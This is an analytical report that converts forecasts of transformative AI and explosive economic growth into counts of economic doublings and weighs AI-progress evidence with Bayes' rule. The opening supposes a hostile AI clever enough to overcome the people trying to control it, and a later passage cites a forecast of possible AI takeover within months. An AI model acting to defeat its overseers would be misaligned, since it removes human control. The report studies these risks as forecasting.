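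In one scenario, an AI is as capable as a person but costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Hardly any employer would pay that, so growth stays near normal, but the AI is still clever enough to overcome the people trying to control it. In another, companies need years to deploy new technology worldwide, whereas a hostile AI only has to defeat its opponents, which takes much less time.

In Kokotajlo's colonial parallel, world growth sped up about 150 years after Europeans became dominant. At the farming-era pace, 150 years was about a sixth of a doubling, which would take about four years today (own calculation). He warns against relying heavily on the comparison because other cases might suggest the opposite.

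According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded. Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then put each version to work, and growth would rise in the months or years before a much better version appeared. He also objected to the colonial parallel, and Kokotajlo takes that objection seriously.

Christiano's reply is most convincing for software, which companies can deliver to millions of customers in a day, and less so where AI needs new factories or robots. Even if he is right, a few months of faster growth would give little warning, because the annual figure for gross world product combines them with the slower months before. Company revenue would probably show the change first.

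Kokotajlo argues that GDP is an unreliable warning, but he does not claim that it will always come too late. This matters for a forecast of the next transition only if the forecaster uses the number of remaining doublings to decide how much time is left to prepare. The transition is a change in growth, so growth statistics are the right way to confirm it, even if they come late.

### Output that the statistics miss

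The statistics may also miss a real change at first. To measure growth, statisticians must separate changes in quantity from changes in price, which is hard when the product itself changes. Suppose AI cuts the price of a contract review from $1,000 to $10, and people buy ten reviews for every one they bought before. Spending falls from $1,000 to $100. If statisticians treat the AI review as the same service, they record a tenfold rise in output. If they treat it as a new product worth $10, they record a 90% fall (own example).

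In the discussion of the Metaculus essay, Erdil gave a 20% chance that growth has not slowed since 1960 and only appears to have done so because of errors in measuring inflation. Measured world growth fell from about 6% in 1965 to about 3% now, so the errors would have to account for about three percentage points a year today. That is roughly four times De Long's generous allowance for new goods (own calculation), so 20% looks high for the world as a whole. A smaller error is quite plausible, but an error of one point a year since 1965 would add only a little over 0.8 to the count of elapsed doublings (own calculation), too little to change most forecasts based on past growth phases.

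The productivity J-curve can also hide early progress, because national accounts mostly leave out what firms invest in reorganising. The steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer all required costly reorganisation before they paid off. Suppose a company with 100 employees asks five of them to redesign its work around AI. It now sells what 95 people produce but still pays 100, so its measured productivity drops by 5%, even if the new procedures are worth more than the lost sales.

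Uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. If it rises from nothing to 2% of GWP over five years, measured growth is about 0.4 percentage points too low in each of those years. An AI sector that made up 0.4% of GWP and doubled within the year would add about the same amount, so the two could cancel out (own calculations). Data centres and chips, by contrast, count as investment as soon as companies buy them. An AI boom can therefore raise GDP before AI has made anyone more productive, while the reorganisation that would make people more productive temporarily lowers measured GDP.

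## Turning dated forecasts into doublings

Most forecasts of advanced AI are dates. At 3% annual growth, the economy would double between December 2026 and the spring of 2050, so any earlier date is less than one doubling away. Nearly all current forecasts of AI capabilities fall within that period. Most forecasts of economic growth include no transition before 2050, mainly because the forecasters doubt that even very capable AI would change growth much.

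### Converting a whole distribution

A forecaster might give a 10% chance of transformative AI by one date, 50% by a second and 90% by a third. Multiplying the years until each date by the doublings per year gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in doublings. The percentiles stay in the same order as long as output keeps growing, because a later date then means more doublings.

The assumed growth path matters because more doublings fit into the same years if growth speeds up before the endpoint. Suppose the growth rate rises by the same percentage every year until AI arrives. Let *r*₀ be today's growth rate and *r*₁ the rate at the endpoint, both continuously compounded, so that *r* = ln(1 + *g*). The number of doublings in *T* years is then

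*n* = *T* · (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (ln 2 · ln(*r*₁/*r*₀)).

The table applies this to endpoints one, ten and thirty years away (own calculations).

| Growth path | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 3% | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| Rises from 3% to 6% | 0.06 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| Rises from 3% to 10% | 0.08 | 0.81 | 2.4 |
| Rises from 3% to 30% | 0.15 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

The assumed path of economic growth changes the number of doublings by at most about a tenth of a doubling when transformative AI is forecast for next year, but by more than three when it is forecast for thirty years from now.

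Some forecasters expect growth to speed up. In Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020), the median forecast of 52 forecasters in January 2025 was $348 trillion in 2020 dollars, with quartiles of $191 trillion and $1,115 trillion. Gallup's *The Coming $100 Trillion* gives the IMF's figure for 2025 as $120 trillion, or roughly $100 trillion for 2026 in 2020 dollars. The median forecast therefore implies 1.8 doublings by 2047, and the quartiles imply 0.9 and 3.5 (own calculations). Only the lower quartile is close to what steady 3% growth would produce. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2047 could reasonably convert that date into 0.9, 1.8 or 3.5 doublings.

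Using a single growth path for all percentiles can also be wrong. A forecaster might expect a boom before an early arrival of transformative AI and weak growth before a late one. An arrival in 2040 could then come after more doublings than an arrival in 2050, so a given percentile of the date forecast would no longer correspond to the same percentile of doublings. Such a forecaster would have to simulate dates and growth together.

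### Bio Anchors

When Erdil wrote his 2022 essay, the best-known forecast of transformative AI was Cotra's Bio Anchors report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra used biological anchors, including the evolution and brain-lifetime figures that Davidson later borrowed, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and then projected when someone could afford that much. The forecast's endpoint is a capability, transformative AI as Cotra defines it.

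According to Karnofsky's summary, Cotra's report puts the probability that transformative AI arrives by 2036 at more than 10%, by 2055 at 50% and by 2100 at 80%. Erdil assumed that the economy doubles every 20 years, so the 14, 33 and 78 years from 2022 to those dates equal 0.7, 1.7 and 3.9 doublings. Erdil's own estimate, based on the technology, was similar but slightly later, at two to five doublings.

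The same dates are 0.4, 1.2 and 3.2 doublings away when counted from the end of 2026 at 3% growth. About 0.17 doublings of the drop in the median are due to the four years that have passed, and the rest to the slower growth rate (own calculations).

### What forecasters now expect of AI

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach three levels of capability. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets the same standard for research staff. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

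In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their main evidence came from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues' several extrapolations gave medians for the Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. In economic doublings, the range is 0.01 to 0.07 (own calculation).

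Their forecasts have moved a lot in a short time. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Lifland's median for TED-AI or AGI as 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and the start of 2035 in January 2026. Over that period, the number of doublings left before the median date rose from about a quarter to 0.38. The November range puts it near 0.05, so the whole swing covers only a third of a doubling (own calculations). As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

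Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. This implies a median between 0.05 and 0.09 doublings. Mowshowitz also reports that Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, or 0.02 to 0.04 doublings. Christiano was describing a possibility, so those figures are not a median, and a takeover is a different endpoint from a Superhuman AI Researcher.

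In their 2025 podcast interview, Erdil and Besiroglu put AGI about thirty years away, which is 1.2 doublings from now (own calculation). Theirs is the only recent capability forecast here with a median above one doubling.

Economists are less certain that very capable AI is close. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. In its rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title. The end of 2030 is 0.17 doublings away.

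### From capable AI to faster growth

None of these capability forecasts includes a date for when growth will change. Metaculus has several questions about the gap between reaching the capability and the change in growth, but the available answers are from late 2024 and January 2025, and some come from only a few dozen people.

The median forecast in Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) was that the first year with world output 25% higher than in any earlier year would come four years after AGI. Those four years add 0.17 doublings if growth stays at 3% until the jump, or 0.55 if it climbs steadily to 25% (own calculations). The quartile forecasts were two years before AGI and almost fifteen years after.

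A second group of forecasters expected slower growth. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth* had a median of 9.3% and an upper quartile of 20.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the previous answer, which gave an even chance of a year of 25% growth within four years of AGI. The forecasters may have had different kinds of AGI in mind, or expected a brief burst of growth. But adding four years to a capability forecast relies on the first answer, and a similar group's answer to a similar question implied a much longer wait.

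A forecast about growth can also imply some of the growth that precedes the forecast event. In June 2025, Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) had a median of December 2052 and quartiles of December 2037 and 2123. At steady 3% growth, the median would be 1.1 doublings away. But the event requires ten years of growth averaging 6%, which alone amount to 0.84 doublings. If growth is 3% until those ten years begin, the median is 1.5 doublings away and the quartiles are 0.9 and 4.6 (own calculations).

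This correction lowers the chance of the event within one doubling from 46% to 30% (own calculations, interpolating between the quartiles). If growth stayed at 3%, one doubling would take until 2050, but with the faster decade included, it is complete by late 2040. Erdil also gave a 15% chance to 6% growth without any transition, for example through a boom across most poor countries.

### Forecasts of growth itself

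*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Ten are 1.5 percentage points or less, the lowest being economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.07, and two are between 2.5 and 2.8. Most concern the United States or Europe, but additions of this size would not bring explosive growth even if they applied to the whole world. Adding 0.07 points to annual growth would raise the number of doublings over ten years from 0.43 to 0.44. Adding 1.5 points would raise it to 0.64, and adding 2.8 points would raise it to 0.81 (own calculations).

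The other two estimates are much higher. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario for AGI, machines take over all tasks within twenty years and growth is about 18% a year. GATE, a model that Erdil and others built at the research group Epoch AI, projects GWP growth of 30% by 2035 under its default settings. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the published range of extra annual growth as 0.1% to 30%. Over ten years, the ends of that range differ by 3.7 doublings (own calculation).

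GATE assumes a planner who invests whatever is best for society, so its projection is not really a forecast. The model's best investment in AI for 2025 was about $25 trillion, around 35 times what the four largest AI spenders plan to spend in 2026. Erdil himself did not expect US growth to average 30% over the following ten years and said his timelines for such growth were longer.

The survey by Karger and colleagues is more useful here because it includes probabilities. The median economist expected American growth of 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The median AI expert expected 2.5% in the first period and 3% in the second. Even in the rapid scenario, the medians for 2045–2049 were 3.5% for economists, 4% for superforecasters and 5.3% for AI experts. The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario puts the American economy in 2050 25% above their unconditional forecast, or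 about a third of a doubling (own calculation).

Economists explained that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants, chips and data centres take years to build. Some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' long-run disagreement came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how fast they expected AI to improve. Agreeing on when AI will become highly capable would therefore leave most of the disagreement about growth unresolved.

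### The chance of explosive growth within one doubling

At 3% growth, the end of 2049 is almost exactly one doubling away, so the survey's forecasts for 2045 to 2049 give a rough answer. The economists' combined forecasts imply about a 1% chance that American growth will average more than 10% in those years. AI experts' forecasts imply a slightly higher chance, and superforecasters' a slightly lower one. The chance of explosive growth should be smaller still, unless it came before 2045 and had already ended. In the rapid scenario, the chance of growth above 10% rises to about 5% for economists and 10% for AI experts.

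In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters answering a similar question gave a 60% chance that, if human-level AI is developed, world GDP will grow by at least 30% in at least one of the next 15 years. A single exceptional year is easier to reach than a five-year average, but that can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 5% and 60%.

Combining the 60% with Lifland and colleagues' chance of TED-AI before 2028 gives a 21–39% chance that both TED-AI arrives by then and a year of explosive growth occurs by about the end of 2042 (own calculation). Later arrivals of AI would add to this chance. But in some of these cases, the economy would double more than once before growth reached 30%. If the growth rate rises by a constant percentage each year, it can go from 3% to 30% within one doubling only if the rise takes less than six and a half years, even if it starts today. GATE's default projection,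 read this way, reaches 30% after about 1.4 doublings (own calculations). So explosive growth within one doubling requires both an early start and a fast rise.

On the 2047 question, Metaculus forecasters give a 5.4% chance that output will exceed $100,000 trillion, about a thousand times today's. That would take ten doublings in 21 years, or average growth of nearly 40% a year, so they give at least a 5.4% chance of explosive growth before 2047 (own calculation). In some of these scenarios, explosive growth would begin only after the first doubling.

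### The forecasts side by side

The next table converts each forecast into doublings from December 2026, assuming 3% growth unless otherwise stated. Percentiles other than the 10th and 90th are labeled in the entry. The conversions are this report's own, except for the first row, which uses Erdil's doubling time.

| Source | Date of forecast | Endpoint | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
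|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, counted from 2022 | 2020 | Transformative AI (capability) | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.9 (80th) |
| Bio Anchors, counted from now | 2020 | Transformative AI (capability) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 (80th) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2025 | AGI (capability) | – | 1.2 | – |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | AI surpasses people at most tasks (capability) | 0.17 (14th) | – | – |
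| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (capability) | – | up to 0.05 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI (capability) | – | about 0.05 | – |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (capability) | – | 0.05 to 0.09 | – |
| Metaculus, with 6% growth in the last ten years | June 2025 | Ten years of GWP growth averaging over 6% | 0.9 (25th) | 1.5 | over 6 |
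| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | US growth above 10% | over 1 | over 1 | over 1 |

The last row assumes that such growth, once it began, would last until 2045–2049. The Metaculus row has no exact 90th percentile because forecasters put a 20% chance on the event happening after 2170 or never.

### Why the capability forecasts are so short

Most recent capability forecasts extrapolate measures of AI that change within months. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought that METR's measure of task length was doubling every four months, and Lifland thought every four and a half. A four-month doubling time means about seventy doublings per economic doubling (own calculation). If the trend can reach a threshold at all, it will therefore probably do so within a small fraction of an economic doubling.

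Even large changes in the threshold then make little difference. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder must succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but in April he lowered this to one year. That threefold change is 1.6 doublings of task length, which take about six months at his pace, or 0.02 economic doublings (own calculation). A forecaster who expects more than one economic doubling before transformative AI has to believe that the trend will stall or that it measures the wrong thing. Erdil takes the second view, since he counts the core abilities that AI still lacks.

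Recent AI progress has been closer to the faster forecasts of capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. A one-year delay is only 0.04 economic doublings. But Todd scored predictions about AI's abilities, and someone who underestimates those can still be right that the economy will respond slowly.

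## Combining the historical prior with evidence about AI

Erdil's 2022 essay used Bayes' rule to combine the history of past growth phases, which most forecasts that give a date leave out, with evidence about the state of AI, which estimates based on growth phases don't include. He thought the state of AI was what one would expect if a transition were two to five economic doublings away, but that this evidence was too weak to outweigh history. AI has changed enormously since then and the historical record hardly at all, so the same calculation may now give a different result.

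### Erdil's factor of six

Erdil estimated that AI would look as it did in 2022 if the world were two to five economic doublings from a transition. He also found it hard to imagine transformative AI arriving without at least one more doubling.

The exponential model of past growth phases gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, or odds of about 1 to 6. For a forecaster to reach even odds, the state of AI would have to be six times as probable if a transition was within two doublings as if it was further away. Erdil thought the evidence came "nowhere close" to that.

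Erdil raised his forecasts only slightly above the historical estimate, mainly because most forecasts of imminent transformative AI relied on one long extrapolation. In that extrapolation, a model the size of a human brain, trained with as much computation as evolution had used, would match people at difficult tasks, and this ability would then directly transform the world economy. Erdil considered the argument too uncertain to justify a large departure from the historical estimate.

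The factor of six applies only to the claim that a transition is within two doublings, and Erdil's own reading of the technology counts against that claim. Suppose the AI of 2022 was five times as probable in a world two to five doublings from a transition as in any other world. The chance of a transition within two doublings then falls from 14% to 8%, while the chance within five rises from 29% to 57%. A factor of 3.6 would put the median at five doublings (own calculations). So Erdil could have rejected a median of two and still accepted one below five, far short of the historical median of eleven. Whether he would have accepted one depends on how strongly he thought the evidence favoured his range, which he did not quantify.

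The 14% also includes transitions not caused by AI. Erdil gave AI a 65% chance of being the cause if a transition came within about a century. If the same share applies to the next two doublings, the chance of an AI-caused transition in that time is 9%, and evidence would have to favour one by a factor of 10 to bring the chance to 50%. Evidence about AI should also change the 65%. If it favours an AI-caused transition within a century by a factor of six over every other outcome, the chance that AI is the cause of a transition in that period rises to 92% (own calculations).

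### How strong the evidence would have to be

If the prior chance of a transition within some number of doublings is *P*, a Bayes factor of (1 − *P*)/*P* raises it to even odds. The table shows this factor for the exponential and lognormal models, each with ten elapsed doublings, and for the mixture that gives the exponential about two thirds of the weight (own calculations).

| Even odds of a transition within | Years at 3% growth | Exponential | Lognormal | Mixture |
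|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings | 117 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 doublings | 47 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 doubling | 23 | 13 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 doublings | 12 | 26 | 5.4 | 12 |
| 0.25 doublings | 5.9 | 53 | 11 | 23 |
| 0.05 doublings | 1.2 | 264 | 54 | 113 |

The lognormal model already gives better than even odds of a transition within five doublings, so its factor there is below 1.

Evidence favors a transition in the next doubling by a factor of 13 if it would appear in 90% of worlds with such a transition and 7% of worlds without one. Evidence that strong is not extraordinary. For a transition within 0.05 doublings, the 7% would have to be 0.3%.

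A general impression of AI could not be evidence that strong, because a world 0.05 doublings from a transition looks much like one that is 0.2 doublings away. Suppose the evidence proved that a transition would come within a quarter of a doubling (by late 2032) but did not show when. The exponential prior would then give only a 20% chance of a transition within 0.05 doublings (own calculation). Anyone who expects one in 2027 needs a trend precise enough to distinguish 2027 from 2032. Lifland and colleagues have such trends, but they forecast what AI will be able to do, and a transition could follow years later or never.

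### What has changed since 2022

GWP has grown by about a fifth of a doubling since Erdil's essay. Adding this growth to the exponential model lowers the chance of a transition within two doublings from 13.6% to 13.5% and raises the median from 10.9 to 11.0 doublings (own calculations). Almost any evidence that could change his conclusion therefore has to be about AI.

Three developments stand out: the length of the tasks AI agents can finish, the open problems AI has solved, and the speed-up of AI research. The question is how much more probable each was in a "near" world, where the transition comes in the next doubling, than in a "far" one.

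#### Longer tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks models' 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. With that length doubling every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since, it would have been only a minute or two in the summer of 2022 (own calculation).

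This growth is less decisive than it looks. The tasks are mostly well-specified software work whose results a computer can check, so companies can let a model attempt many problems and reinforce whatever worked. An employee who knew the software might also need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers took. And by METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of some length will complete about a third of them on every attempt and another third on none. In August, Lifland and colleagues considered it unclear whether any finite time horizon would be long enough for AI to replace a company's software engineers.

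Data from inside AI companies show that models handle much shorter tasks in ordinary work than benchmarks predict. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark scores predict the same success rate on tasks 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

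If the gap stayed constant, it would hardly change the count of economic doublings. A factor of 33 is five doublings of task length, which take 20 months at the four-month pace, or 0.07 economic doublings (own calculation). But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because from June to October the length of OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. A widening gap would be a serious problem for forecasts based on that trend.

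Most scenarios with a near transition require agents that can work for a day, but such agents didn't have to exist by 2026, since a transition in 2045 would have left plenty of time to build them. They could also exist if the transition is far off, because AI could master software and stall elsewhere. A Bayes factor of two or three in favour of a near transition seems reasonable (own judgement).

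#### Solved problems

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

A forecaster in 2022 would probably have given this a tiny chance of happening by 2026, but that alone does not favour a near transition. If the chance was 2% assuming a near transition and 1% assuming a distant one, the Bayes factor is only two (my own example).

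For someone with Erdil's views, it should be even closer to one. He expects AI to acquire specialised skills such as mathematics and programming more easily than common sense or the ability to carry out long, messy projects. His view therefore predicts a far world in which AI proves famous theorems but can't run an office. The proof is stronger evidence for someone who thought great mathematics needs the same general abilities as most other work.

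#### Faster AI research

The most relevant new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into one index. Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's investigators are confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this acceleration, and they attribute most of the present speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. They saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though they changed their minds about this several times during the investigation.

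Several caveats apply. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't judge it.

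Employees' estimates add little evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their speed-up as high as 12 times, which METR's investigators treated as very weak evidence. A faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, because of its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

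Still, AI that speeds up AI research is stronger evidence of a near world than a solved theorem is. It could also happen in a far world, mainly because the process may not sustain itself. The research loop sustained itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but this share varied widely with how fast AI's efficiency in using computing power improved. It was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

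Learning that efficiency progress was in the fastest fifth would therefore multiply the odds of a self-sustaining loop by about six (own calculation). Nobody can make that update yet, because published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Such a loop also would not be a transition by itself.

### When a measurement is surprising

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

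To update, they applied a form of Bayes' rule, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. They then also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, and the median moved later, because most of the futures that matched the November figure had been improving faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November. An earlier data point can therefore matter as much as the November figure.

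However, the method assumes the measurements are correct. Suppose the model was right to give a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and there was a 10% chance that METR would report one even if the true figure was much lower. The chance that the reported speed-up is real would then be 29%. If the chance of a false report were only 1%, that figure would rise to 81% (own example). A very surprising measurement should make a forecaster doubt both the model and the measurement. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

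How far to update also depends on what a forecaster already believed. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz changed his own forecasts only slightly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing such a speed-up for months. He suggests in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report were making updates they should have made earlier. A forecaster who had already accepted the companies' accounts would count much of the same evidence twice by making another large update.

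### Evidence with a common cause

Combining the three developments also risks double counting. Multiplying Bayes factors is valid only if each observation adds evidence that the others don't already provide. Progress on long software tasks and mathematical proofs and gains in Anthropic's benchmark scores may all have come from AI companies learning to train models on problems with checkable answers.

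Suppose AI becomes very good at checkable problems in 90% of near worlds and 30% of far ones. Where it does, each of the three developments has an 80% chance of happening, and elsewhere each has a 5% chance. Each development alone then has a Bayes factor of 2.6. But after seeing one of them, we can already be fairly sure that AI is good at checkable problems, so the other two add little evidence. The factor for all three together is 3.0, which raises the chance of a transition within one doubling from 7% to 19% under the exponential prior. Multiplying the three separate factors would incorrectly give 18 and raise the chance to 59% (own example).

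The same caution applies to the forecasts for 2027. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the quality of AI's research judgement, employees' self-reported speed-ups, and the share of research tasks that AI performs. Most of the results fall in 2027, but these methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from several.

Tasks that computers can't check would provide more independent evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added some to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. 80,000 Hours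 also found that AI still struggled to run a business, in experiments that included a real café and shop where AI managers dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

These failures are evidence for a distant transition, because Erdil's view predicts them and they are hard to reconcile with a forecast of superhuman research in 2027. The evidence is only moderate, because someone who expects the change in late 2027 can answer that judgement will improve by then, as software skills did.

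Forecasters also should not be counted as separate observations, because they all follow the same news, and ten revisions may reflect one new model release. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks well-known researchers' median dates. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, whereas during 2025 only Benjamin Todd had done so and several others had moved theirs later. The article points out that good Bayesians should not be able to predict the direction of their next update. If they can, they should make that update now.

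### Impressive AI without economic effect

A transition needs both capable AI and an economy that responds to it. Most of the new evidence concerns only AI capabilities, which limits how much it can raise the chance of a transition.

Davidson (2021) estimated about a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Suppose only such AI could cause a transition in the next doubling, and that it would do so 30% of the time. Proof that the AI was coming would then raise the chance of a transition from the exponential model's 7% to only 30%. That is a Bayes factor of 5.6, well below the 13 needed for even odds. If the AI would cause a transition half the time, the Bayes factor would be 13 (own calculations). In either case, evidence that only makes such AI more likely would have a smaller Bayes factor than proof.

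Someone who puts the chance of a transition within one economic doubling well above 50% therefore also needs strong evidence about the economy. World growth is still ordinary, but earlier transitions gave so little warning that growth would probably look ordinary even if a transition were near.

Demand for AI is some evidence of an economic effect. 80,000 Hours reports that the price of renting an H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though newer chips were available and the world's AI computing power was tripling each year. Customers must be getting something valuable from AI models. This makes a large AI industry more likely, but it doesn't necessarily make a transition more likely.

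### How much a weak prior should count

Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, replied to Erdil's essay in 2022 that its prior was too weak to constrain forecasts much. Two transitions provide very little information about how long growth phases last. Barnett argued that even if the phase model was correct, the many observations of present-day AI could easily outweigh the prior.

Barnett also thought Erdil was using history for the wrong purpose. He agreed that extrapolating past growth gives only a weak reason to expect a transition within about a century. He thought the more important lesson was Kremer's loop between population and ideas, which AI could restart by replacing workers. We would then use history to predict what happens once such AI exists, and estimate when it will arrive from evidence about the technology.

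Erdil did not think the historical data supported Kremer's mechanism. He said his belief that population matters for innovation came mostly from other sources. He expected AI to start another growth phase that would last for some number of doublings and then end, rather than an acceleration that continued until it hit physical limits.

Barnett is right that good evidence should be able to overturn a prior based on two cases. Ordinary evidence could provide a factor of 13, if some of it concerns the economy. But a weak prior doesn't necessarily favour an early transition, because if we don't know how long growth phases last, they could be very long as well as short.

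The assumptions tried earlier for the phase models give quite different requirements for even odds within one doubling (own calculations):

| Prior | Chance within one doubling | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 27% | 2.7 |
| Exponential, every rate equally likely | 11% | 8.5 |
| Exponential, Jeffreys prior | 7% | 13 |
| Exponential, every average length equally likely | 4% | 26 |
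| Pareto, no physical limit | 2.5% | 39 |

Before the evidence about AI is included, all five models put the probability of a transition in the next doubling below 50%. The strength of the evidence needed to reverse that conclusion varies by a factor of 14 across the models. With a Bayes factor of 3, the exponential model with the Jeffreys prior gives a 19% chance and the lognormal gives 53% (own calculations). If everything we have learned about AI since 2022 has a combined Bayes factor of only three to six, the choice between these two defensible models of the past matters about as much as that evidence. That range seems reasonable given how much the observations overlap, but it is a judgement, and a forecaster who gives more weight to METR's unpublished evidence could defend a higher one.

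### Erdil's later forecasts

Erdil has since moved much closer to the forecasts he criticised. In a conversation with Barnett for Epoch AI, he gave a median date of about 2055 to 2060 for US economic growth exceeding 5% a year, presumably because of AI, while Barnett gave 2035 to 2040. At 3% growth, Erdil's dates are 1.2 to 1.4 doublings from now and Barnett's are 0.4 to 0.6 (own calculations). Erdil's 2025 estimate of AGI in about thirty years is consistent with his median.

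Growth of 5% in one country is much easier to reach than a transition, which Erdil in 2022 treated as roughly equivalent to sustained world growth above 10%. If we nevertheless treat his later dates as transition dates, even odds would require a Bayes factor of 9 to 11 under his old prior, and Barnett's dates would require 22 to 33 (own calculations). Erdil's median has therefore moved to a range that he argued in 2022 would need stronger evidence than AI had then supplied, although the different endpoint accounts for some of the change.

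Erdil's reasons for expecting a long wait had also changed. He now pointed to AI's inability to act sensibly over long periods, use common sense, and handle routine physical work. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines. Evolution took a very long time to produce some of these abilities, which he takes as a sign that they are complex.

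The 2026 evidence that agents can finish a day's software work counts against the idea that AI can't act over long periods, at least when someone has specified the task clearly. The same year's failed evaluation designs and struggling AI shop managers fit Erdil's view well. If agents begin to succeed at that kind of work too, we will learn much more from it than from another proof, because Erdil's account predicts the proofs but not competent managers.
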